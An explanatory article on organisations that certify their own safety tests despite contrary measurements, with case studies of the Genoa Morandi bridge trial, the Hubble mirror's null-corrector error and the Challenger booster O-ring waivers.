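# Organisations That Certify Their Own Safety Tests Against Contrary Measurements

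## What it means for an organisation to certify its own tests

Self-certification is a declaration by the organisation that makes or runs a system that the system meets its safety requirements. Much of ordinary engineering depends on it. It becomes a problem when the organisation also has a contrary measurement, which is a reading or test result that, taken at face value, contradicts the claim that the system is fit for service. In the case of the Morandi bridge in Genoa, a director asked who certified the structure and, by his own account, learned that the company did.

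The bridge was a motorway viaduct. On 14 August 2018, in heavy rain, about 200 metres of it fell and 43 people died. Autostrade per l'Italia (Aspi) ran the bridge on a concession from the Italian state, and its subsidiary Spea inspected it. The Benetton family, whose holding company was Edizione, controlled Aspi at the time.

Gianni Mion had been chief executive of Edizione and had sat on Aspi's board. In May 2023 he told the Genoa court about a meeting in 2010, which L'Indipendente (2023) dated to 16 September. Those present included Giovanni Castellucci, then chief executive of Aspi, and Riccardo Mollo, its general manager, along with officials from Spea. According to Mion, it emerged there that the bridge had an original design defect and might collapse. He asked whether anyone could certify that it was safe. ANSA and BBC's *Genoa bridge disaster* both quoted Mollo's reply as "there's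 the self-certification". Mion told the court that he saw two choices, closing the bridge or having an outside body certify it. He pressed for neither, partly out of fear for his job, and called this his greatest regret.

The only source for all of this is Mion's memory of a conversation nearly thirteen years old. He had told a prosecutor the same in July 2021, and Terzogiornale (2023) quoted an intercepted conversation in which he used very similar words, though there he spoke of asking "Castellucci and his managers" and did not single out Mollo. Mion has therefore been fairly consistent, but his own earlier statements are not independent corroboration. He also testified that nobody at the meeting thought the bridge would really fall, which makes the exchange look less like a conspiracy. The Local's *‘Serious design flaw’* included this detail. TGCom24 reported that defence lawyers called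 his statements unreliable and wholly without objective reference points. In May 2026, at a separate trial over other motorway structures, Mion took back parts of his evidence. The retractions printed in Il Giornale's *“Giovanni delegava”. Il manager ci ripensa* concern Castellucci's style of management, not the self-certification remark. The judges in the bridge trial did not admit these retractions.

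All 59 people who were on trial when Mion testified denied wrongdoing. Castellucci described himself as responsible but not guilty. In April 2026 he told the court from prison, where he was serving a sentence for an earlier motorway disaster, that he had recommended strengthening the bridge from 2010 onwards and that no expert had ever raised an alarm (Genova24, *Ponte Morandi, Castellucci dal carcere*, 2026). Defence lawyers blamed an original defect in stay cable number 9, which failed, and argued that no maintenance programme could have prevented the collapse.

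On 16 July 2026 the court convicted 32 of the 57 remaining defendants. Castellucci received 12 years; prosecutors had sought 18 and a half. Mollo received eight years and six months for negligent collapse and negligent manslaughter, according to the text of the ruling in Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, Castellucci condannato a 12 anni*. Prosecutors had sought 12 years and eight months for him (Sanremonews, *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza*, 2026). It is not yet public whether the judges believed Mion about the 2010 exchange. Their written reasons are due by 12 January 2027 (L'Adige, *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza*). The verdict is not final. Castellucci intends to appeal, and Italian law allows at least two rounds of appeal (The Straits Times, *Former Italian motorway boss sentenced to 12 years’ jail over Genoa bridge*). The prosecutors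 have also announced an appeal.

The court convicted nobody of falsifying inspection reports, a charge brought mainly against Spea's inspectors and technicians. Some forgery charges against one ministry official expired, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morandi Bridge*. In IVG.it's *Sentenza Ponte Morandi* (2026), the defence lawyer Rinaldo Romanelli said the paper reports cited in the indictment had never existed, because inspectors uploaded their data and did not print it. The digital reports went to both Aspi and the ministry, and by his account the judges found no intent to hide anything, though they did find fault with the procedure in Spea's manual. Romanelli is not a neutral source. But if the written reasons support him, the inspectors filled in their forms honestly on a bridge that was heading for collapse, and the fault lay higher up, in what inspectors were required to record and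 what managers did with the forms.

### From requirement to signature

A certificate comes at the end of a sequence. Suppose a footbridge needs a steel cable. The sequence starts with a general requirement that the cable must carry the heaviest crowd the bridge can hold, with a margin. An engineer then turns the requirement into an acceptance criterion, which is the result, fixed in advance, that a test must show for the system to pass. The criterion might be that the cable stretches by no more than three millimetres under one and a half times the crowd's weight for ten minutes.

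Technicians run the test and collect raw data, meaning whatever the instruments or operators recorded before anyone selected, corrected or summarised it. Someone condenses the data into a report, perhaps two pages from several thousand readings, and compares the result with the criterion. An authorised person signs a declaration that the cable meets the requirement. Finally, a customer or regulator approves the cable for service, often based only on the signature and the report.

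Every step discards information, mostly for good reason, since nobody can run a bridge authority from raw strain gauge readings. But this means a contrary measurement can be lost at several points without anyone forging a number. An analyst may correct it as an instrument error. Whoever writes the report may average it with better readings. Or the criterion may have been wrong from the start, which is probably the hardest failure to notice, because everyone applying a bad criterion can do careful and honest work.

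ISO/IEC 17000, whose current edition dates from 2020, is the international standard for the vocabulary of conformity assessment, its general term for checking things against requirements. It divides the work into functions. Selection is choosing what to test and how, and determination is the testing itself. In review, someone considers whether the tests were suitable and the results sufficient. A decision follows, and then attestation, which is issuing a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. Review needs watching because an organisation in a hurry can skip it without leaving a gap in the paperwork. In the footbridge example, review is when somebody ought to ask whether three millimetres was a sensible limit and whether the report left out any readings.

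### Who signs

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the object, as an airline does when it inspects an aircraft before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object, but the provider often pays for the assessment, so the assessor may still have a commercial reason to please it. The standard reserves the word "certification" for third parties and calls a first party's statement a "declaration". This makes "self-certification" a contradiction in terms, though ordinary speech and most people who write about safety ignore the distinction.

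Delegated certification does not fit neatly into the standard's three-party scheme. In US aviation, for example, the regulator authorises a company's own employees to certify its products on the government's behalf, while the company pays their salaries.

An inspection company does not become a third party just by having a separate name. Spea, which inspected Aspi's network, had its own chief executive and staff, but prosecutors argued that Aspi controlled it much more tightly than Castellucci had admitted and paid too little for proper inspection (agency report carried by Espansione TV, 2025). Roberto Tomasi, who took over running Aspi in 2019, testified that the network was in substantially worse condition than Spea had reported. The state did not see itself as providing a second check. In Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, difesa ministero*, the lawyer for Michele Franzese, a ministry official,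 argued that checking the structures was the concession-holder's job. The court still convicted Franzese, with a suspended sentence of just under two years.

Organisations certify their own tests mostly for practical reasons rather than out of bad faith. The people who built a thing know where it is weak and which loads matter, while an outsider has to learn this, usually from them. Outside testing also costs money and takes time, because the tester needs equipment, access and an available date. For a structure that needs inspecting every quarter for fifty years, fully independent inspections would be a large recurring expense. But makers can also use their knowledge of the structure to think of a plausible excuse for a bad result.

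The outside certifier Mion wanted might not have saved the bridge. The defence maintained that the fatal defect was mortar badly injected at the top of pier 9 during construction, and that it was discovered only when experts took the wreckage apart. But the court-appointed experts found both construction defects and corrosion that they attributed to a lack of significant maintenance, Blitz Quotidiano reported. An outsider could have missed the mortar and still found the corrosion, which might have been enough to get a lane closed or the repairs done sooner.

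### What to do with a failing result

A failing result does not oblige an organisation to scrap the system. It has three legitimate responses, and each has a close imitation.

When a cable fails a safety test, the organisation can repair it and run the same test again, against the same criterion. It can also imitate a repair by leaving the cable alone and changing the criterion, or how inspectors score against it, until the cable passes. Criteria do sometimes deserve changing, and the organisation is acting in good faith if it would have made the same change had the cable passed.

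An organisation can retest if it states a cause for distrusting the earlier result, such as a gauge out of calibration. Without such a cause, repeating the test only raises the chance of getting a pass. Suppose a cable has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one test, and that the tests are independent. The chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 66 per cent for three attempts and 83 per cent for five. An organisation that keeps only the pass can therefore certify a cable that usually fails. When there is a stated cause, the new test replaces a void one, so the cable doesn't get an extra chance to pass. The same cause must also void any passes it affects, such as those recorded on the faulty gauge.

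An organisation can also grant a waiver, a formal decision to proceed although a stated requirement is not met. A proper waiver still records the result as a failure. It names the requirement, the result, the reason for accepting the risk, who accepts it and, preferably, an expiry date. Waivers go wrong when the same one is renewed year after year and people stop reading it, or when the person signing lacks the authority or technical knowledge to accept the risk.

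An override is a decision by someone with authority to set aside a failing result, or an objection based on it, whether or not anyone records the decision. Some overrides are correct, since instruments break, junior engineers misread them, and someone has to make the final decision. An override is dangerous when there is no written reason for it that another person could later check.

A dispute from the Genoa trial shows how hard the distinction is to draw from outside. In October 2017 Michele Donferri Mitelli, then head of maintenance at Aspi, told a meeting about inspectors' scores to "take them all back" and return them all to 40. A colleague secretly recorded him. Higher scores meant earlier and costlier repairs, and the prosecution took the remark as pressure to save money. His lawyers replied that he was speaking of a different viaduct, where inspectors had overrated merely cosmetic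 flaking, and that he had asked for scores to be raised on other occasions (Liguria24, *Ponte Morandi, la difesa di Donferri Mitelli*, 2026). Either account fits the recording. A written reason beside each altered score would have done much to settle the dispute. Donferri Mitelli was sentenced to 11 years for his part in the collapse.

### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to any case of this kind: what the test measured, who had the authority to certify it, how the contrary measurement came to be discounted, and who else could see the raw data.

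At Genoa, the measurement was a score for defects visible on the surface. The prosecutors themselves wrote that such scores could not concern the bridge's structural safety, a concession that a defence lawyer cited in Genova24's *Ponte Morandi, la difesa degli ex dirigenti di Spea* (2026). A good score was therefore not evidence that the bridge was structurally safe. If Mion is right, the company held authority and the ministry was content with that.

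How the contrary evidence came to carry less weight is still disputed. Alfredo Mortellaro, who coordinated the ministry's inquiry, testified that the operator's own documents showed some parts of the bridge in a critical state, and that when he put this to Aspi's best designers, some agreed and some did not (Espansione TV, 2023). In 2019 ANSA relayed a newspaper's account of a document from Aspi's risk office that allegedly went to the boards of Aspi and its parent company, Atlantia. The document listed a risk of collapse from 2014 to 2016 and a "risk of losing stability" from 2017. Aspi replied that its board's instructions were to manage risks with the utmost rigour. The softer wording could reflect new information or only a preference for milder language, and the ANSA report does not show which. Sensors on the bridge had already been out of action since 2015, when maintenance work cut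 through them.

The defence said that the transport ministry had an estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of the cables had corroded, but that the figure never reached the technical committee that reviewed the plan to strengthen the stays in 2018. Baffico reports in *Ponte Morandi, l'affondo della difesa* that two photographs of cracks did not reach the committee either. The court sentenced one of the committee's members, the engineering professor Antonio Brencich, to four years and two months. He had for years been among the bridge's sharpest critics.

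## The Hubble telescope mirror: two correct instruments dismissed as unreliable

The inspection scores at Genoa could not have shown whether the bridge was structurally safe. The builders of the Hubble Space Telescope had better evidence, because two of their instruments showed that the main mirror was the wrong shape, but the engineers concluded that the instruments were at fault.

The Perkin-Elmer Corporation of Danbury, Connecticut, made the telescope's 2.4-metre mirror for NASA and finished polishing it in April 1981. In October 1983 the company issued a verification report declaring that the mirror "complies with design and verification requirements" and could go into the telescope. *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, written in 1990 by George Rodney, NASA's head of safety and mission quality, reports that nobody from quality assurance signed the verification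 report. A space shuttle carried the telescope into orbit on 24 April 1990, and two months later NASA announced that the telescope would not focus.

NASA appointed a six-member board under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to find out why. The members impounded the test equipment, which had stood almost untouched since 1982, and published their findings in NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). The company's declaration was wrong, but the board did not report that anyone had falsified data.

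### How a null corrector guides the polishing

A spherical mirror is easy to test but forms poor images. Hubble's mirror had to be a hyperboloid, which departs slightly from a sphere and is hard to check directly. Opticians test such a mirror with a null corrector, a small set of lenses or mirrors that alters the test light so that a correctly shaped mirror looks like a sphere. An interferometer combines the light returning from the mirror with a reference beam, which produces bright and dark stripes called fringes. If the fringes are straight and evenly spaced, the mirror matches the null corrector. A bend in a fringe marks a place where the glass is too high or too low.

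Technicians photograph the fringe pattern, convert it into a contour map, polish a little glass off the high places and test again, until the fringes are straight. This gives the mirror whatever shape is built into the null corrector. If that shape is wrong, careful polishing copies the error into the glass and the final test still looks excellent. Perkin-Elmer's mirror matched its null corrector to better than 0.014 of a wavelength, which was closer than the contract required.

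### A lens 1.3 millimetres out of place

Traditional null correctors contained only lenses. Perkin-Elmer doubted that one would be precise enough for Hubble, so it designed a reflective null corrector with two small mirrors and one lens. Engineers could calculate the shape it would produce from the dimensions of the three parts and the distances between them. Those distances had to be accurate to within 10 micrometres. When the board measured the instrument in 1990, the lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, about 130 times the permitted error.

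The assembly records were gone, so the board could only reconstruct what probably happened. Engineers positioned the lens with a metal rod of known length, by reflecting a beam of light off the rod's polished end. A cap with a small hole in it fitted over the end to keep the beam centred. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole, and the beam apparently bounced off the cap instead of passing through the hole to the rod. Trials with the same equipment in 1990 showed that this mistake was easy to make, and even likely.

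A warning came during assembly, when the screws that adjusted the lens ran out of travel before it reached its supposed position. Somebody inserted spacers to move it further. A NASA representative remembered approving a formal review of the spacers, but the board found no paperwork for one. The design was supposed to let engineers recheck the distances at any time, which had helped Perkin-Elmer win the contract. But the company had made the longer rod for Hubble in a single piece, which no longer fitted inside the assembled instrument, and nobody measured the distance again.

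The resulting error in the mirror was 0.4 wave rms, where a wave is 632.8 nanometres, the wavelength of the red laser light used in the test, and rms (root mean square) is a kind of average over the whole mirror. The light leaving the mirror was therefore off by about 250 nanometres on average, ten times the specified tolerance. The specification called for 70 per cent of a star's light to fall within a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds. Physics Today's *Hubble Space Telescope Makers Pay for Costly Mirror Mistake* reports that only about 15 per cent did.

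### The two contrary readings

One contrary reading came from the inverse null corrector, a device that imitates a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it beneath the reflective null corrector at the beginning and end of each test session. If the reflective corrector had been sound, the interference fringes would have been almost straight. They were visibly curved in February 1981, before the polishing was finished. The curvature came back each time, and no adjustment removed it. The engineers blamed spacing errors inside the inverse corrector and kept using it only to check alignment, although one designer said it was also meant to calibrate the reflective corrector.

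Their suspicion had some basis, because the inverse corrector was very sensitive to alignment and the 1990 investigators found a mistake in its design calculations. One witness raised the possibility that somebody had granted a waiver for a spacing error in it, though the board could not verify this. But the design mistake was much too small to account for the fringes.

The other contrary reading came in May 1981 from a refractive null corrector, the traditional kind made only of lenses. Perkin-Elmer had used one for the early shaping of the mirror and used it again to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre, which the reflective corrector could not measure because its own mirrors had holes in them. The fringes curved across the whole mirror, but the procedure covered only those near the central hole, and nobody analysed the rest. When several people did so in 1990, they found an error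 of 0.4 wave rms.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers regarded the reflective corrector as "certified" and the other two instruments as "uncertified". NASA's board found that the engineers had not defined either word, and it could find no document certifying the reflective corrector. In June 1983 the company reported that it had certified the instrument "by measurement of its components" and their assembly, saying that nobody could test a null corrector as a working whole. One of those measurements was the faulty lens spacing, so the certification relied on the error it should have caught.

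Rodney looked for the records behind the two labels. Inspectors had watched and signed off on the assembly of the "uncertified" refractive corrector, but he found no evidence that any quality inspector had seen the final assembly of the "certified" reflective one. He thought neither instrument had an acceptable history by normal aerospace standards.

### Too coarse to confirm, good enough to refute

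Perkin-Elmer gave the other instruments' readings little weight because it believed that only the reflective corrector could measure to 0.01 wave rms. This reasoning was mistaken, because an instrument much too coarse to confirm that a mirror meets a fine tolerance can still reveal a large error. A ruler marked in millimetres will show that a shaft is a centimetre short, even though it can't confirm that the length is correct to within a hundredth of a millimetre.

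If an instrument measures an error as *r* and is accurate to within *a*, the true error lies between *r* − *a* and *r* + *a*. The reading confirms that the error is within a tolerance *t* only if *r* + *a* is no more than *t*, and refutes it only if *r* − *a* is greater than *t*. For Hubble's mirror, *t* was about 0.04 wave rms, a tenth of the actual error.

The board reviewed an analysis of the two dismissed instruments as built, which put the inverse corrector's accuracy at 0.14 wave rms and the refractive corrector's at 0.02. The tolerance was 0.04, so the inverse corrector was too inaccurate to confirm that the mirror met it, but any reading above 0.18 would have shown that the mirror did not. The inverse corrector showed an error of about 0.4. Subtracting its full possible inaccuracy leaves 0.26, more than six times the tolerance. The same calculation for the refractive corrector leaves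 0.38.

| Instrument | Accuracy (wave rms) | Error it showed | Least error left after allowing for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse null corrector | 0.14 | about 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Refractive null corrector | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

The engineers did not have these accuracy figures in 1981. But to dismiss the inverse corrector's reading, they had to believe that the device was wrong by about 0.4 wave, and there is no sign that anyone worked out whether an error that large was possible. The inverse corrector tested the reflective corrector, the refractive corrector tested the mirror polished to match the reflective corrector, and both tests showed errors of about the same size. For both readings to be false alarms, two instruments of different design would have needed separate faults that happened to match. Optical consultants hired by NASA in 1990 concluded that a cross-check would have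 produced discrepancies "too large to ignore", although they also thought the reflective corrector was the logical choice if the company was to rely on only one.

The same reasoning discouraged a test of the complete telescope. A fully accurate test would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, because it needed extra mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. People on the project believed that a less accurate test would be useless, but the board thought a much cheaper test could have detected an error this large. Perkin-Elmer did test the assembled telescope through a small aperture, but only to see where it focused. The telescope lay on its side, sagging under gravity, and nobody used the results to check the mirror's shape.

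### Behind the locked door

Perkin-Elmer's optical operations division assembled the reflective and inverse correctors in a room with a cipher lock, and only its own measurement engineers could enter. The company's product assurance manager, whose department covered quality and reliability, told investigators that his staff had not known about the work until the reflective corrector was moved to the test tower. The quality representative at the tower could not go onto the top platform. He mostly made sure that nobody dropped anything on the mirror, partly by tethering loose objects to the engineers before they went in.

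NASA had one quality representative to cover two sites that worked almost around the clock. He said his supervisor told him to leave the measuring area to the engineers. Company managers apparently justified the restrictions by citing trade secrets and classified military technology. Rodney found this unconvincing because the product assurance manager had the necessary clearances, and he suspected that managers were really worried about inspections causing delays. The company's quality manager said he had protested verbally to management several times, but nobody found a written protest. Until 1982, the product assurance department reported to the telescope's project manager, who was also responsible for the schedule.

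Letting the inspectors in might not have been enough. Most of them knew little about optics, and the test procedures generally did not state what a correct result would look like. If the procedure for the inverse corrector had required nearly straight fringes and set a limit on how far they could deviate, even an inspector with no training in optics could have recorded a failure, and somebody would have had to explain it.

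People who did understand optics either did not see the tests or could not get their concerns heard outside the division. The designer of the reflective and inverse correctors told the board that he had never been up the tower to see the reflective one in use. Some of the division's technical staff were deeply concerned by the conflicting results and told the head of measurement and the division manager, who kept the matter inside the division. Some of the staff remained unhappy with the decision to trust the reflective corrector alone.

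NASA, the customer, also made it hard to report problems. According to its board, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the project, seemed to believe in settling problems at the lowest possible level and treating any that surfaced in a review as a sign of bad management. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* reports that John Mangus, a board member, saw a link with the management climate in which NASA had tolerated damage to the shuttle's booster joints before the Challenger explosion. Optics & Photonics News' *Hubble* recalls a Perkin-Elmer briefer who, when asked about a component that had failed its specification, replied that it "exceeds specification in a negative direction".

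### What NASA accepted, and what it knew

Perkin-Elmer's proposal had said plainly that the company would rely on a single test instrument and would not test the optical performance of the assembled telescope, and NASA agreed. Because the mirror was so difficult to make, NASA had also required Perkin-Elmer to pay Eastman Kodak to make a spare, which Kodak polished using two null correctors of different types. The board had every reason to think Kodak's mirror was the right shape. Testing one company's mirror with the other's instruments would have provided an independent check, but the two companies were rivals and exchanged little technical experience, and nobody did it. NASA chose Perkin-Elmer's mirror for the telescope.

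The board cautioned that its judgments benefited from hindsight, since its members knew there was an error to find. The people they were judging had been working amid a several-fold rise in costs, a slipping schedule, faulty guidance sensors and a threat of cancellation. These are good reasons not to call the curved fringes obvious. But in a memo of 21 May 1981, without the benefit of hindsight, an audit team inside Perkin-Elmer recommended testing the mirror's shape by a different method to look for "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector". The team also suggested a simple check of the assembled telescope with a flat mirror about 12 inches across. Rodney found no record of how managers answered the recommendation, and the company never did a second test.

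Perkin-Elmer may have kept the contrary readings from NASA. Bill Colvin, NASA's inspector general, told Congress in 1993 that one of the company's engineers had been "haunted" by the fringes from the refractive corrector, and that as far as his team could determine, Perkin-Elmer had not shared the conflicting results of that test (FYI's *Science Committee Hearing on Hubble Space Telescope Repair Mission* (1993)). The company denied wrongdoing and insisted that NASA had all the data. NASA's engineers did assess one set of fringe photographs midway through the work, which appeared to confirm Perkin-Elmer's methods.

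Allen said NASA was also "100%" to blame, because it was responsible for supervising the work whatever the contractor did (Los Angeles Times' *3 Tests That Found Hubble Flaw Ignored, Probe Finds*). The Justice Department argued that Perkin-Elmer "knew or should have known" of the defect, which could mean either concealment or carelessness. In October 1993 Perkin-Elmer agreed to pay $15 million and Hughes Aircraft, which had since bought the optics business, $10 million. Other aerospace companies had worried that the government meant to make contractors pay for honest mistakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes, Perkin-Elmer to Pay U.S. for Hubble Telescope Flaw*. The two companies admitted no liability, and the settlement did not establish who had known what.

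## The Challenger booster joints: damage accepted flight after flight

Unlike Perkin-Elmer's engineers, who dismissed the readings that contradicted them, the people responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets accepted that theirs were real. They knew that hot gas was burning the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, measured the damage when the boosters came back, and decided each time that it was tolerable. On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle's twenty-fifth flight, a joint in the right-hand booster failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

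Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. Before each flight Thiokol certified in writing that its boosters were ready. Marshall's project manager endorsed the certificate and sent it to the shuttle programme manager in Houston, who reported to NASA headquarters. The fullest account of how this system handled the damaged seals is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

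### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The rim of one case (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap between them, and putty filled the space between the rings and the burning fuel to keep hot gas off the rubber. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards, compressing the air behind it and forcing the first ring, the primary, tightly into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint in the same way. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as designed.

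The first contrary measurement came in 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew. Thiokol filled a case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal rims bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres), which loosened the seal when it was needed. Engineers called this joint rotation. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the rims would bend towards each other and squeeze the rings harder. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not believe it would cause significant problems, and planned no further test of it.

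Marshall's own engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1978 and 1979, his branch chief signed two memos, drafted by Ray, that warned of leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When Ray visited an O-ring manufacturer in 1979, its staff told him that the ring was being used beyond what it was designed to do. Thiokol and Marshall were still arguing about the size of the gap in August 1985, when they agreed to devise a "referee test", which was unfinished when Challenger made its last flight.

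### From warning to waiver

NASA graded parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. According to the same entry, nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

A year later, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. It was the worst erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, a joint that crews assembled at the launch site. Marshall did not enter it in the system that tracked flight problems, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

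In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted Ray's conclusion and dropped the "R". The joint was now officially a single point of failure, with loss of mission, vehicle and crew as the listed consequence. This broke a programme rule that such systems must be able to survive one failure. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

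With the waiver, NASA formally accepted a joint with no reliable backup, but several of the managers involved thought they were accepting a much smaller risk. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle programme, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Neither the waiver nor the new classification included that assumption. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

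O-ring erosion occurred again in a field joint in February 1984, on flight 41-B. This time Marshall opened a problem report, which stated that no remedial action was required. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The design had allowed no erosion, and the criterion for accepting some was written after the joint had failed to meet that requirement.

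One precaution, the leak check before launch, made the damage more likely. Technicians pumped air between the rings to test the seal. Putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure, so from flight 41-B onwards they tested the field joints at 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty, and these holes later focused hot gas on the primary ring. As technicians raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed in testimony that the check could cause the problem he was most worried about. But without the check, nobody could be sure that a ring was sealing.

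Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the same might happen on the next flight, but concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to Marshall's review, but by the time it reached headquarters it was a single chart with no mention of temperature.

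### A launch constraint waived six times

The most serious damage before the accident was in a nozzle joint on flight 51-B, in April 1985. The primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring also began to erode. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint in response. Under Marshall's rules, it stayed in force until someone fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

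Mulloy told the Commission that he had checked each time whether the latest damage was within "our experience base", and whether earlier tests still supported flying. He was judging whether the damage would be any worse than before, although the rules required judging whether it would happen again. His technical case was that putty had hidden a bad ring during a low-pressure leak check, and that testing at 200 pounds would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should at least be suspect for the field joint. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check.

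In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the joint problem, although its engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, explained why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff had wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy said he rejected the idea, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called this a clerical error. As a result, Challenger launched with neither an open constraint nor a recorded waiver.

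### The safety factor of three

By then NASA and Thiokol had a figure for how much erosion a ring could withstand. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's managers argued that the primary ring could erode three times as much as in the previous worst case and still seal. That ratio depends heavily on which damage is compared. The figures in this table come from the Commission's report, and the ratios are calculated from them.

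| Damage | Depth (inches) | Deepest cut with which a test ring still sealed (inches) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst erosion in a field joint | 0.053 | 0.125 | 2.4 |
| Predicted maximum, using the later test | 0.090 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| Predicted maximum, as argued in 1984 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 1.06 |
| Worst erosion in a nozzle joint | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.7 |

None of these gives a factor of three. Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, wrote that the figure came from flight 51-C, where gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a ring failed when cut to a depth of one radius. But 51-C was not the previous worst case. Mulloy used the 1981 erosion in his testimony and got a factor of about two and a half.

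Feynman, a physicist who sat on the Commission, thought the calculation was misconceived. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, so that it can cope with unexpected loads or flaws in the material. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The rings were not designed to erode either, and because nobody knew why the damage varied from flight to flight, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

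He also criticised the 0.090-inch maximum. Thiokol's engineers had fitted a formula to data from a similar material, and some of those data points were twice the value the formula gave. Erosion of 0.180 inches would therefore have been unsurprising, but no ring had been shown to seal with a cut that deep. The erosion on flight 51-B was 0.171 inches, close to that figure.

Feynman's argument allows for tolerating some damage. He wrote that past success was no guarantee "unless it is completely understood", and mentioned that aviation regulators were considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow, provided that engineers had analysed it with well-tested models. He complained that nobody had done this for the boosters. He found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, a part was certified for half the time that two samples had run without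 failing. After turbine blades began to crack, the earliest at 1,375 seconds, the limit for those blades became 1,375 seconds. Eventually a blade counted as having failed only if it had broken right through.

Even a sound margin for erosion would not have accounted for the cold, because the tests on cut rings showed only how much rubber the seal could lose, not how quickly a stiff, cold ring would move into a widening gap.

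### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F at launch. That evening they joined a conference call with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, which the Rogers Commission later reconstructed from testimony. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, argued that cold rubber would be slow to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The secondary ring was a reliable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and a delay in the primary could use up that time.

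In 1985, Thiokol had tested whether a squeezed O-ring could follow metal plates as they moved apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when technicians stopped the test after ten minutes. Photographs from flight 51-C also showed jet-black grease between the rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

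The recommendation not to launch below 53°F was easier to attack than it should have been. The limit came from the coldest previous launch, which had produced the worst soot, so 53°F was not known to be safe. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring at 75°F. When the listeners asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Mulloy could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither used a real joint.

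Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, thought Marshall had grounds to question the 53°F figure. But he could not see how Marshall could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature at which the motor was qualified to operate. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours however cold the air was.

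George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Mulloy remembered saying something to the effect that a 53-degree rule might delay the launch until April. He said he was objecting to the invention of a new launch criterion the night before launch, after 24 flights without one.

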